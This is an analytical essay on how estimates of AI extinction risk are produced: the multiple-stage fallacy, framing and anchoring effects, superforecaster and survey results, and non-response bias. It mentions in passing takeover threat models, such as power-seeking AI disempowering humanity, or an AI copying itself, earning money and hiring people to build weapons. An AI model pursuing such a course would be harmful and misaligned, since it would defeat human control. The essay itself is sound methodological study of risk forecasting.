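Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers to warn that AI could kill everyone, thinks that multiplying many steps produces probabilities that are far too low. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* presents the argument using a forecast Nate Silver made in August 2015. Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to become the Republican presidential nominee, gave him at most a 50% chance at each, and arrived at about 2%. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four of the stages. On Silver's figures, Trump had a 25% chance of passing the other two, but prediction markets put Trump's chance of the nomination at 75%.

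The original 2% may have been reasonable, as Arbital concedes. Silver's more likely mistake was to assume that a candidate who had already beaten expectations four times would still have only even odds the next time. People find it hard to imagine how much they would change their minds if something that surprising really happened.

A hypothetical example shows how much this can matter. Suppose that controlling advanced AI is either hard, so that each of six steps toward catastrophe has a 90% chance, or easy, so that each has a 20% chance. A forecaster who finds the two equally plausible should give the first step 55%. If that step happens, it is evidence that control is hard. By the sixth step, the forecaster should be almost sure that control is hard and give about 90%. The correct probability of all six steps is 26.6%, but a forecaster who forgets to update and gives every step 55% gets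 2.8%.

Many people are also reluctant to give any probability close to 100%, especially if they have read about the dangers of overconfidence. Someone who never goes above 90% for any step cannot put a six-step outcome above about 53%, however strong the evidence, and each added step lowers that maximum. This method also leaves out every route to the same outcome that skips one of the steps.

Carlsmith raises all of these problems himself. He seems to have made a real effort at updating: he writes that severe failures become much more likely if dangerous systems are tempting to build and hard to make safe, and he gives such failures 65% on that assumption. To check whether the number of steps mattered, he rewrote the argument with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, which multiply to 4.6%, close to his original estimate. This is only weak reassurance, because he had got used to thinking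 in six steps and was trying to keep his answers consistent.

Another test is how a critic of long chains rates the steps in the short version. Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky also works, gave the three premises 85%, 95% and 95% in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. These multiply to 77%, which Soares thought was probably still a bit low. His answer is about 17 times Carlsmith's for the same three steps, so most of their disagreement must be about AI and not about how many steps the argument should have.

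The complaint about missing routes is correct. Carlsmith calls his product a lower bound even for the kind of catastrophe he has in mind, since someone might, for example, build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity without any strong incentive. He would add only a percentage point or two for such cases. Critics have also called the 80% for incentives too low, because companies are now openly trying to build AI agents. But Carlsmith's premise concerns incentives to build systems with all the abilities he lists, and a useful agent might lack one of them. Even raising the 80% to 95% would bring the total to only 6.1%.

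Yudkowsky concludes that nobody should use the method. The programmer Jeff Kaufman disagrees. Yudkowsky had called his step-by-step estimate of whether cryonics would work an egregious example. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, Kaufman (2016) replies that he had made each probability conditional on the earlier ones, and that he had wanted cryonics to work. He also points out that two examples are too few to establish a track record. Businesses routinely predict what share of visitors will buy something by estimating each stage separately, and in his experience they do much better that way than by guessing the overall rate. But those businesses can count how many people pass each stage, which nobody can do for AI catastrophe.

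### Lists of ways to survive

The blogger Bentham's Bulldog gives a more recent chain in a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The blogger estimates a 10% chance that people never build superintelligent agents and, if they do, a 70% chance that ordinary training makes the agents safe enough. If that fails, there is a 70% chance that better alignment methods work. If those fail too, there is a 60% chance that people notice a near miss and shut the AI down, and if they don't, a 20% chance that the AI is unable to defeat humanity. Catastrophe happens only if none of these five things happens, so its probability is 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8, or 2.6%. The blogger separately estimates a chance of about 8% that AI leads to extinction or disempowerment in other ways, such as through deliberate misuse.

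Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, calls this an instance of the multiple-stage fallacy. Bentham's Bulldog had anticipated the charge and replied that each probability already assumed the earlier hopes had failed. But that assumption probably didn't lower the later probabilities enough. If ordinary training doesn't make AI safe, alignment is probably harder than the blogger now thinks, yet the estimate uses the same 70% chance of success for the next set of methods. Lowering that number to 40% doubles the final estimate to 5.2%.

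Harms also gives an example in which multiplying steps raises the estimated risk. To survive superintelligence for the next hundred years, humanity must survive it in 2026, in 2027, and so on. Someone who knows nothing about the year 2093 might modestly put survival in that year at 99%. Multiplying that figure across all hundred years gives a 63% chance that AI kills everyone. Harms uses this to ridicule people who fall back on a vague general impression at each step. It also shows that the multiple-stage fallacy does not always bias estimates toward optimism. The fallacy lowers the probability of whichever outcome has the long list of requirements, so forecasters will tend to underestimate the risk if they list the requirements for catastrophe and overestimate it if they list the requirements for survival.

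Soares prefers to think about the requirements for survival. *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* (2022) puts the chance of ruin in our lifetimes above 90%, because Soares believes most possible outcomes are ruinous and humanity would have to steer a narrow course between them. Eli Lifland, a forecaster who reviewed Carlsmith's report, likewise thought Carlsmith should have asked how the world could reach a state in which catastrophe is very unlikely, not just how it might avoid one particular catastrophe. Lifland's own estimate was 30%. But *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* points out that a long list of alternative ways for something to happen can make it look too likely. If survival depends on meeting ten requirements and a cautious person gives each a 90% chance, the implied risk is 65%.

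Neither list is neutral, and the right choice depends on what happens when a step fails. If dangerous AI would be easy to contain unless a special chain of events occurred, it is natural to list the requirements for catastrophe. Yudkowsky and Soares's supporters deny that containment would be so easy. When another reader of their book argued that any one of several objections would lower the risk to 10–20%, *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* answered that this treats one dangerous chain of events as the only one. On that view, most of the danger remains even if one step in the chain is refuted.

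### The conjunction fallacy

The opposite charge is that step-by-step scenarios make catastrophe seem too likely. People often judge a detailed story to be more probable than a simpler claim it contains, a mistake called the conjunction fallacy. Fallacy Files' *The Conjunction Fallacy* uses the example of a prediction that President Joe Biden will be removed from office and Kamala Harris will become president. This can't be more likely than Harris becoming president, since she could also become president by winning an election. The longer prediction may still feel more likely because it includes a cause. Similarly, a story about an AI that copies itself across the internet, earns money and hires people to build weapons could raise a reader's estimate of the overall risk, even though each added detail makes that story less probable.

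Multiplying guards against the conjunction fallacy in its strict form, because a product of probabilities can never be higher than its smallest factor. Carlsmith's 5.1% is far below the 40% he gives to his least likely premises. The criticism therefore applies better to people who read a scenario and then state a single number than to people who multiply.

Vivid detail could still inflate the individual steps. Carlsmith lists ways AI systems might acquire money, influence and weapons, and a reader who has imagined them may find each premise easier to believe. Readers who already worry about AI could also assign each step too high a probability because they sympathize with the conclusion. If the estimate for each step were ten percentage points too high, a true probability of 1.6% would become 5.1%.

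Carlsmith's own account provides some evidence for this. He notes that he and the friends and colleagues he discusses AI risk with most are heavily selected for being concerned about it. He also has a general sense that predictions this specific usually turn out to be wrong. He tried to allow for both doubts in his numbers but could not say by how much. Both are reasons to suspect that his estimate is too high, while the omitted routes suggest it is too low. We don't know the size of either effect, so it is more informative to see how people outside his circle judged the same premises.

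### What superforecasters made of the premises

Good Judgment, a forecasting company, had Carlsmith's premises assessed by superforecasters, people with top records in earlier forecasting tournaments. The superforecasters first answered alone, then argued on a shared platform, and updated their answers in May 2023. The table compares their medians with the estimates of Carlsmith and two of his other reviewers, the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and the philosopher David Thorstad.

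| Premise | Carlsmith | Superforecasters | Kokotajlo | Thorstad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible and affordable | 65% | 80% | 77% | 75% |
| Strong incentives | 80% | 90% | 90% | 20% |
| Alignment much harder | 40% | 58% | 75% | 0.1% |
| Over $1 trillion in damage | 65% | 25% | 90% | 30% |
| Humanity disempowered | 40% | 5% | 95% | 0.5% |
| Existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% | 98% | 98% |
| Product of the six | 5.1% | 0.2% | 44% | 0.00002% |
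| Stated overall estimate | 5% | 1% | 65% | 0.00002% |

The superforecasters were more worried than Carlsmith about the early steps. Their medians imply a 42% chance that people can build these systems, have strong incentives to do so and find them hard to align, which is twice Carlsmith's 21%. But they gave only a 0.5% chance that such a situation would end in existential catastrophe, compared with his 25%. Most of that gap comes from the step between a trillion dollars of damage and the loss of human control. Carlsmith compares a trillion dollars to about six Hurricane Katrinas, so governments and companies would have plenty of room to react before humans lost control, and the superforecasters evidently expected them to do so.

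The superforecasters gave higher figures than Carlsmith for half of his premises, which is evidence that sympathy with the conclusion did not inflate all of his estimates. He may still have been too generous in the later steps, about which there is the least evidence. But the superforecasters could also have failed to imagine how much worse things would look if the earlier steps had really happened, which is the error that Yudkowsky warns about. Their answers to the last premise, that permanent human disempowerment would be a catastrophe, may differ from his for another reason. Carlsmith regards this question as mostly one of ethics, and was unwilling to defer to forecasters on it. Replacing their 40% with his 95% would raise the product of their medians only to 0.5%.

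The bottom rows of the table bear more directly on the multiple-stage fallacy. The superforecasters' overall estimate was five times the product of their medians, and Kokotajlo's was about one and a half times the product of his figures. Both gaps are in the direction that critics of long chains predict. Part of the superforecasters' gap may arise because the median of many people's products can differ from the product of their medians. This does not apply to Kokotajlo, who was answering only for himself. He had raised the multiple-stage fallacy as an objection to the report. Most of the other reviewers reported the product of their figures as their overall estimate.

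Thorstad's answers show how much a single step can change the result. His figures for difficult alignment and for disempowerment are 400 and 80 times lower than Carlsmith's, and together they account for nearly all of the difference between Carlsmith's estimate of one in 20 and Thorstad's of one in several million. Thorstad's answers also contradict the idea that everyone drifts toward moderate probabilities. The dozen reviewers' estimates ranged from his up to Soares's 77%, so the method helped identify where they disagreed but did little to make them agree.

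### Mixing many people's answers

In 2022 the Future Fund, a charitable fund linked to the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, offered prizes for essays that would change its mind about AI. It put the chance of catastrophe at about 15% if people develop human-level AI. It said a figure below 3% would be a major change, and one entrant reported 1.6%.

The entrant borrowed a method from Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord, who had used it to "dissolve" the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why nobody has seen any sign of alien civilizations. The average number of civilizations is a poor guide to the chance that there are any. If God flipped a coin and created ten billion civilizations on heads and none on tails, the average would be five billion, but finding no aliens would be unsurprising because half of all flips would produce none.

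To do the same for AI, the entrant asked 42 readers of online forums about the steps in a version of Carlsmith's model. A simulation then picked one respondent's answer at random for each step, multiplied these answers, and repeated this 5,000 times. A very low answer at any step makes the whole product low, however high the other answers are, because no probability exceeds 100%. About half of the simulated risks were below 3%, while about one in twenty was 50% or more. The entrant concluded that we probably live in a world where the risk is low, but might live in one where it is very high, and that funders should try to find out which. The 1.6% is the geometric mean of the simulated odds, while the arithmetic mean of the simulated risks is about 9.6%.

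Several commenters objected to that choice. A person who doesn't know which of the simulated risks is correct should use their arithmetic mean, as with two equally plausible accounts of AI. The comparison with aliens doesn't hold here, because the Fermi paradox is about the chance that the number of alien civilisations is zero, which an average can hide, while the chance of catastrophe is already a probability. The entrant replied that both means were defensible summaries and that the spread of the results mattered more than either. That is a reasonable defence of the simulation, but it doesn't justify using 1.6% as an estimate of the risk.

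Another problem is that the simulation treats a person's answers to different steps as unrelated, even when they reflect a consistent worldview. Suppose one respondent gives each of six steps a 10% probability, for an overall risk of one in a million, and another gives each step 99%, for a risk of 94%. Someone who trusts them equally should put the risk at about 47%. But if the simulation picks between their answers separately at each step, the products average only 2.6%, because nearly all of them include at least one 10% answer.

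When each survey respondent's own answers are multiplied together, the results average about 17.3%. Mixing the answers of different people lowers the average to 9.6%, and switching to the geometric mean lowers it further, to 1.6%. Respondents' direct estimates of the overall risk roughly matched the products of their own steps. So splitting the question into steps did not by itself lower this group's estimates much, although people who answer both kinds of question in one sitting may adjust one answer to fit the other.

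## Experiments on how the question is asked

The form of a question can change people's estimates of the risk, whether they estimate it step by step or all at once. The most dramatic example comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which superforecasters and specialists estimated the risks from various threats to humanity in 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the tournament and also asked the public some of the same questions.

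### 2% or 1 in 30 million

The public survey had 912 respondents. All were college graduates, largely from the UK and the US, according to Bridget Williams, who wrote about the tournament with the institute. Their median probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 2%, and their median for extinction from any cause was 5%. Both figures fell between the medians of the superforecasters and the specialists.

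In a follow-up survey, the institute first showed people from the same sample ten events with known probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning in one's lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). Respondents then filled in the X in "a 1-in-X chance" for each risk. The median estimates fell by a factor of more than 500,000.

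| Outcome by 2100 | Asked as a percentage | Asked as "1 in X", after examples | First answer divided by second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction caused by AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |
| Extinction from any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |

The median for AI hardly changed relative to the median for all causes. It was 40% of the all-cause median in the first survey and 50% in the second. People's sense of how AI compares with other dangers seems to have been much steadier than their sense of the absolute risk. Baruch Fischhoff and Donald MacGregor found something similar with diseases in *Judged Lethality* (1983), which asked people how deadly various ailments were in four mathematically equivalent ways. Estimates for influenza differed more than tenfold depending on the format, but people ranked the ailments in much the same order in each one.

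The list of examples, such as how rarely lightning kills people, contained no evidence about AI, so it must have changed how respondents turned a vague sense of "unlikely" into a number. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, suggested a similar explanation in an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. He said that people who give a low probability often don't know the difference between 2% and 1 in 300,000, and thought Lina Khan's optimistic 15% might reflect the same problem.

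The experiment can't establish that the first answers were hugely inflated or that the second ones show what people really think, because the institute changed the format and added the examples at the same time. Either change could have moved the answers. People asked for a percentage tend to pick a whole number from 1 to 99, and anyone who wants to go lower has to use decimals. People mostly see "1 in X" odds for lotteries and freak accidents, and several of the institute's examples were of that kind. Respondents may also have taken a list of tiny probabilities, shown after they had already answered once, as a hint that their first answers were too high.

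The institute later tried a list without the lowest examples, and several respondents chose the lowest probability that was left. As Karger said, they may have been badly calibrated, or they may only have wanted to say that the risk was very low. Either way, their answers depended on where the list stopped, so 1 in 30 million is no better a measure of belief than 2%.

Estimates of asteroid risk give an independent reason to doubt the lower figures. In *The Precipice*, Toby Ord put the chance that an asteroid or comet causes an existential catastrophe at about one in a million per century. The public's second median for extinction from all causes together, 1 in 15 million by 2100, is less than a tenth of that. Even Narayanan and Kapoor accept scientific estimates for asteroids, so the second answer was probably too low for extinction as a whole, though this doesn't show that 5% is right.

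A larger experiment could separate the effect of the examples from that of the answer format by using four groups. Two would answer in percentages, one after seeing rare events (0.0003% for lightning) and one after seeing common ones, such as rolling a five with a die. The other two would see the same lists but answer in the form "1 in X". If rare examples lowered the answers in both formats, the examples would be mainly responsible.

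According to *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023), people generally see a "5% chance" as less risky than "1 in 20". Someone who thinks extinction is possible but very unlikely might therefore answer 0.1%, yet find "1 in 1,000" alarming and choose a smaller probability. That would push answers in the direction the institute observed, though a 600,000-fold effect would be surprising.

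### Whether experts would move as much

An employee of the institute, writing in a personal capacity, thought that the tournament's participants were probably less affected than the public. Most of the experts had settled views on the subject before they joined, and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. A reader agreed but pointed out that a smaller shift could still be enormous. If a change of format divided the experts' 3% median for AI extinction by 10,000 and the superforecasters' 0.38% by 1,000, both medians would be roughly 1 in 300,000, the chance of dying from lightning.

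Both positions are guesses, because nobody appears to have published a repeat of the "1 in X" experiment with superforecasters or experts. *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)* listed better ways to elicit low probabilities among five research topics that the institute set itself after the tournament. In September 2024 Karger said that the institute had not yet tried the experiment on either group. In late 2025 one of the institute's researchers said that its newer panel of experts would include tests of framing.

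Question wording can affect specialists' forecasts too. AI researchers surveyed for *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) gave inconsistent forecasts depending on whether they had to name a year for a given probability or a probability for a given year. But this effect was on dates, so it provides little evidence about whether different wording would change a 3% estimate of extinction risk to one in a hundred thousand.

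Some expert estimates also never required anyone to choose a tiny number. Carlsmith gave his six premises probabilities between 40% and 95%, a range where percentages are the natural way to think, and multiplied them to get 5%. The percentage format could have inflated that result only by inflating the individual steps. Someone who would call a step a 1-in-10,000 chance might write 1% because it already looks small. Such inflation is less plausible when a person thinks carefully about a step and decides it is close to even odds. The "1 in X" experiment is therefore a strong reason to ignore the absolute level of the public's quick answers, but a weaker reason to discount estimates that people have reasoned out in stages.

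### Anchors, fifty-fifties and lists of options

Psychologists have studied several mechanisms that could affect these estimates. The best known is anchoring, in which people start from a number they have just seen and don't move far enough away from it. In 1974 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described an experiment with a wheel of fortune rigged to stop at 10 or 65. They asked people whether African countries made up more or less than that percentage of the United Nations' members, and then asked for an estimate. The median estimate was 25% among people who had seen 10 and 45% among those who had seen 65.

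An anchor can push an estimate of extinction risk up or down. A list that ends with lightning strikes and future presidents lowers the estimate, while mentioning that a famous scientist says 10% raises it for anyone who would have given a lower figure. Because newspapers now report such figures prominently, many people will have seen an anchor before a researcher questions them.

Fischhoff and Wändi Bruine de Bruin argued in *Fifty–Fifty = 50%?* (1999) that many people who answer "50%" mean "fifty-fifty" in the everyday sense of having no idea, rather than a probability. Answers spike at 50 when people can write any percentage, but the spike shrinks when they mark their answer on a printed scale from 0 to 100%, which seems to make them think in numbers instead of phrases. For rare events, the resulting estimates can be far too high. In a large American survey, where many teenagers answered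 50% when asked their chance of dying within a year, their average estimate was almost one in five, although the real figure was below one in a thousand.

People who answer 50% because they don't know pull the average toward 50%, as random noise does, and this raises the average when the risk is small. If 80 people say 1% and 20 say 50% because they don't know, the mean is 10.8% but the median is still 1%. The median stays at 1% only while those who say 50% are a minority. In a US survey described by Rethink Priorities, a research group, the most common answer for the chance that AI causes extinction by 2100 was about 1%, but the median was around 15%, so roughly half the respondents gave answers at or above that level. Some of them were presumably worried, and others may have been unsure and chosen a number near the middle.

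Probability estimates also depend on how the question divides up the possible outcomes. In *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, Craig Fox and Robert Clemen (2005) asked people to divide 100% among a list of outcomes, and varied how finely the list split them. Answers tended toward equal shares for every item on the list. Fox and Clemen suggest that people start with an even split and then adjust it too little. People who knew more about the subject showed less of this bias, but even leading decision analysts, whose work includes eliciting probabilities from others, showed some.

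A simple formula shows what this could do to extinction estimates. Suppose a person really believes that the risk is *p*, but gives a weight *w* to an even split among *n* outcomes, *k* of which involve extinction. The answer is then

(1 − *w*)*p* + *w* × *k*/*n*.

Suppose a person's real belief *p* is 1% and the weight *w* on an even split among the listed outcomes is 10%. The person answers 2.9% if extinction is one of five outcomes, and 5.9% if the only choices are extinction and survival. If three of the five outcomes are extinction by accident, by misuse and by rebellion, their total is 6.9%. A list with one kind of extinction and nineteen kinds of survival gives only 1.4%. The bias is upward when the real belief is below extinction's even share, as it nearly always is for people who think the risk is small, and downward for someone who is almost sure of extinction.

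With two outcomes, the formula is the same as Costello and Watts' noise model with an error rate *d* of *w*/2. So you can't tell from an inflated answer to a yes-or-no question whether the person remembered badly or started from an even split.

Splitting an event into its causes also raises people's estimates of its probability. In an experiment Tversky and Derek Koehler published in 1994, Stanford students estimated the probability that a randomly chosen death in the United States had an unnatural cause. Their average answer was 32%. Other students estimated accidents, homicides and other unnatural causes separately, and their answers added up to 53%. The true share was less than 10%. Tversky and Koehler's explanation, which they called support theory, is that people judge a description of an event by how much evidence it brings to mind, and a detailed description brings more to mind than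 a general one.

Polling by Rethink Priorities fits this. About 9% of respondents named AI when asked to come up with likely causes of extinction themselves, and about 17% picked it from a list. The difference suggests that many people don't think of AI until someone mentions it, but it isn't a clean measure of unpacking, because listing causes and choosing one are different tasks.

A questionnaire that describes several ways AI could kill everyone will thus tend to get higher estimates than one that just asks about extinction. Critics are right to count this as a source of pessimistic error. However, a respondent who has never thought about engineered pandemics or automated weapons may give too low an answer to the short question. The students' case was clear because even their packed estimate was far above the actual statistics. There are no such statistics for AI extinction, so we can't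 tell whether describing AI disasters corrects an oversight or adds an exaggeration. Equally detailed descriptions of how people might prevent a catastrophe would lower the estimate.

### A survey question that changed its meaning

Respondents and researchers sometimes have different questions in mind. The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) has surveyed experts, superforecasters and the public since 2025. One of its first questions described three scenarios for the end of 2030. In the slow one, AI is a capable assistant that can handle about half of the freelance programming jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours. In the rapid one, it writes Pulitzer-quality novels and does years of research in days and weeks. The institute asked respondents what percentage of LEAP panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match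 for the general level of AI progress.

The institute at first announced that the average expert saw a 23% chance of the rapid scenario and a 28% chance of the slow one. But these figures were shares of votes, not probabilities. A pollster who expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote may be almost certain that the candidate will win. A reader, Yarrow Bouchard, noticed the problem, and titotal's *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* then explained how much difference it could make.

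In a variant of titotal's example, a forecaster gives rapid progress a 23% chance. If it happens, the forecaster expects 85% of the panel to recognize it. If it doesn't, the forecaster expects 20% to choose "rapid" anyway, because people disagree about how to describe what they have seen. The expected share choosing "rapid" is 0.23 × 85% + 0.77 × 20%, or about 35%, which is the best answer under LEAP's scoring because it penalizes the square of the error. Under a rule that penalized the absolute size of the error, the best answer would be 20%, the more likely result, so neither answer matches the forecaster's 23% probability of rapid progress.

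Inferring a forecaster's belief from their answer is just as hard. Under the same assumptions about the panel, an answer of 23% implies that the forecaster gives rapid progress a probability of less than 5%. If the forecaster expects every panelist to judge correctly, the same answer implies a probability of 23%. An answer of 50% could come from someone who gives rapid progress a 50% chance and trusts the panel completely, or from someone who expects the panelists to answer at random.

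The institute corrected its public announcement, *Introducing LEAP*, which now states that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will say that the world most closely mirrors the rapid scenario. The correction fixed the description of the question, but it is still unclear how respondents understood it. The scenarios took up three and a half pages, with no reminder of the question at the end, and at least one superforecaster later admitted having misread it. If most respondents ignored the instruction and gave their own probabilities, the original announcement may have been roughly correct by accident.

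The institute asked for predictions of the panel's votes partly because votes can be counted, while a direct forecast couldn't be scored if people in 2030 disagreed about which scenario came true. Karger also argued that a stubborn expert who will call any future "rapid" can still usefully predict what other experts will say. And the report's main findings rested on many other questions. titotal accepted much of this, but recommended asking people first for their own probability and then for a prediction of the panel's answer. The XPT had already done something similar for its long-run questions, asking participants for both their own estimates and predictions of what others would say.

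Bouchard separately objected that even the slow scenario involved a lot of progress, and that respondents had no option below it. The institute replied that some people thought the slow scenario had already arrived. If Fox and Clemen are right, listing three scenarios pulls each answer toward one third, so a person who thought rapid progress very unlikely would probably still give it a noticeable probability. The institute's later wording is more careful. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* reports that economists gave a 47% probability that the moderate scenario would "most closely match" the world in 2030, which leaves room for a world that matches none of the three very well.

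The LEAP question was about the speed of progress, and its error was not a bias toward doom. The error still matters for extinction estimates because people who expect rapid progress usually think the danger is nearer, and because the misreported 23% is easy to quote as a premise in arguments about risk.

### Better ways to ask about small probabilities

Researchers can test ways of asking for probabilities by using rare events whose frequency is known. In an interview, Karger asked Luisa Rodriguez for the chance that an American dies from a bee or wasp sting. Rodriguez guessed less than 1 in a million. After hearing that the chance of dying from lightning was about 1 in 300,000, Rodriguez thought stings were probably more common and raised the estimate to 1 in 70,000. The actual chance was around 1 in 50,000. The lightning example made the estimate much more accurate because Rodriguez could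 reason about how the two risks compare.

That was a single case, and Karger did not know whether examples help on average. A larger project led by Pavel Atanasov was finding that some methods produced more accurate forecasts of unlikely events than others. But in 2024 it had data from only a few hundred people, and Karger warned that the result might not hold up. Karger expected that examples spread across the whole range of probabilities would help. Such a list would push estimates down less than one made up mostly of very unlikely events.

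The evidence on which format works best is mixed. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* recommends presenting the same probability in several ways, and suggests that frequencies such as "3 in 10,000" may work better than percentages below 1%, which need decimals. It also advises against comparing "1 in X" figures with different denominators, because readers can easily misjudge which risk is bigger. But *Use and Communication of Probabilistic Forecasts* (2014) describes conflicting results from experiments with weather forecasts, including one in which people understood probabilities better than frequencies. These studies also mostly test how people read a number they are given, rather than how they produce one.

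Experts can find every standard method of eliciting probabilities hard to use when the event is rare. *How to Elicit Many Probabilities* (2013) describes an attempt to get probabilities from specialists in cancer of the oesophagus. A plain line marked 0, 0.5 and 1 gave them too little to go by, and when they had to put several estimates on one line, they tended to space the marks in a pleasing way. Lotteries, in which an expert compares the event with a gamble at known odds, involved situations that were too strange or too unethical to think about. Asking the specialists to imagine a hundred patients with certain characteristics didn't work either, because the disease is so uncommon in the Netherlands that they could hardly picture that many. Experts would presumably find it even harder to imagine a hundred cases of human extinction.

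Some changes to the question simply make it easier to answer. Steven Woloshin and colleagues (2000), in *A New Scale for Assessing Perceptions of Chance*, tested a scale on which a drawing of a magnifying glass enlarges the range between 0 and 1%, so that people have room to mark a very small chance. An interviewer can also ask for the order of magnitude first (is the risk between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, or lower?) and then for a precise figure. The interviewer can also tell respondents what their answers imply. A person who gives 1% for extinction by any pandemic and 0.8% for extinction by a natural one has implied that four fifths of the danger is natural, and may want to change one of the answers. Such checks can make estimates consistent, but consistent estimates can still all be too high or all too low.

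Extinction, unlike bee stings, also has no base rate, and Rodriguez doubted that skill at estimating one risk would carry over to the other. Karger proposed moving between the two gradually, through intermediate questions such as how likely lightning will be to kill a random person fifty years from now. The present death rate still helps answer that question, but a forecaster also has to judge how technology will change it.

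## Surveys of researchers and who answers them

A well-worded question can still give a misleading average if the people who answer it differ from those who don't. Most claims about what AI researchers think of extinction risk come from a series of surveys led by Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. The latest survey with detailed results is from October 2023. Grace wrote in AI Impacts' *FAQ* in October 2025 that the group had run another in 2024, with results "coming soon". In early 2026, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues) still treated the 2023 survey as the most recent large one.

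### What 2,778 AI authors answered

For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues tried to reach everyone who had published in 2022 at five leading AI conferences or in one leading journal. They found 18,459 working email addresses, and 2,778 people took part, a response rate of 15%. They paid participants $50 each and described the topic as "the future of AI progress", without mentioning risk.

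Most participants answered one of three randomly assigned questions about the probability of human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) report the results in a preprint.

| Wording of the question | Answers | Median | Mean | Share answering 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause this outcome | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
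| Human inability to control future advanced AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| Future AI advances cause it within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

For the first wording, the mean (16.2%) is more than three times the median (5%). The half of participants who answered 5% or less add at most 2.5 points to the mean, so the other half must have averaged at least 27%. The answers are therefore skewed, with many near zero and a long tail from very worried researchers. As in the simpler examples earlier, the tail could come from random error, real disagreement about AI, or both, and the survey can't show which.

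Small shifts in the answers can also move the median a lot. With the first wording, the median was 5% and 47% of participants answered 10% or more, so hardly anyone can have chosen a number in between. With the second wording, the median doubled to 10% only because the share answering 10% or more rose to 51%. The means, which differ by about three points, are a better guide to the difference between the wordings.

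That difference is still odd, because losing control of AI is one of the ways AI advances could cause a catastrophe, so it can't be more likely than all of those ways together. Respondents were assigned to groups at random, so the wording probably raised the answers, as Tversky and Koehler's support theory predicts. Grace and colleagues saw the same pattern in 2022.

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* describes the headlines that followed, reporting that researchers saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. But the questions also covered disempowerment, which people could survive. AI Impacts acknowledges that nobody knows how much of the 5% is for extinction, and that some participants mentioned other outcomes in their written comments. Even if the figure reports the participants' views perfectly, it is too high by an unknown amount as an estimate of extinction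 alone.

### The researchers who did not reply

In a comment on Grace's online summary of the survey results, *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), a reader called lilly suspected that researchers who don't worry about AI had never opened the survey. If so, the published figures exaggerate how worried the field is.

Grace and colleagues checked for this in several ways. Very few people left when they saw the questions about extinction. Of those who started the survey, 95% finished it, and on average 96% of the people who saw a question answered it. AI Impacts calculated that the median would still have been 5% even if everyone who dropped out or skipped the extinction questions had been among the least worried.

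The researchers also looked up public information about 369 people who had replied and 589 who hadn't. People who worked in industry were 61% as common among those who replied as among those who didn't, and women were 66% as common. The industry shortfall probably had little effect on the median, since participants from industry and academia both had a median of 5% on the extinction questions. People in Asia were somewhat less likely to reply, and participants who had studied there gave a higher median, 10%, so a sample that represented Asia better might have been slightly more worried.

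The most informative check used participants who said they had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. These people are unlikely to have taken the survey because AI risk alarmed them, and their median was also 5%. Only 10.3% of all participants had thought about the subject "a great deal", so people strongly worried about AI risk can't have produced the median by themselves.

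These checks don't show what the 85% who did not reply think, and a moderate difference in willingness to reply could affect the results. In another question, put to everyone, participants assumed that machines would one day do every task better and more cheaply than people, and divided 100% probability among five long-run outcomes. About 58% gave at least 5% to an "extremely bad" outcome such as extinction. If researchers who would give less than 5% were just over a quarter less likely to reply than the others, fewer than half of all researchers would give 5% or more. Response rates differed by at least that much between some demographic groups.

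Non-response has a more limited effect on the mean. Suppose the half of researchers with lower estimates were only half as likely to reply as the other half. Correcting for this would lower the mean for the first extinction question from 16.2% to about 11–12%. If they were a tenth as likely to reply, the corrected mean would be between 3% and 7%. Worried researchers' greater interest in surveys could therefore inflate the mean noticeably, but it could hardly turn an average estimate of 0.01% into one of 16%.

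A 2019 survey by Baobao Zhang and colleagues provides a partial independent check. They asked authors from two of the same conferences the question about five outcomes, and about 20% replied. The respondents' median probability for an extremely bad outcome was 2%, compared with 5% in the AI Impacts surveys of 2016, 2022 and 2023. The lower figure could reflect a different mix of participants, but because people favor round numbers, a fairly small shift in opinion could also have produced it.

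A better test, which AI Impacts suggests as a further step, would be to offer a random group of researchers much more money, so that more of the uninterested ones reply, and see whether the estimates fall. In 2024 it also asked people who declined the survey for their reasons, but only twelve gave any. Two said they declined partly to prevent consequences they expected from such research, such as campaigns to slow AI down or a focus on long-term risks at the expense of other problems. The absence of such people would inflate the results, but twelve volunteers can't show how common they are.

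### Who enters the field and what they gain

Even if every AI researcher replied, the results could still be skewed, because the field might attract people with unusual views. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that people who already believe AI is powerful are more likely to go into AI research, which would inflate estimates of the risk. To confirm this, someone would have to ask students for their views before they specialize and then compare those who enter AI with equally well-informed students who choose another field, but no one seems to have done so.

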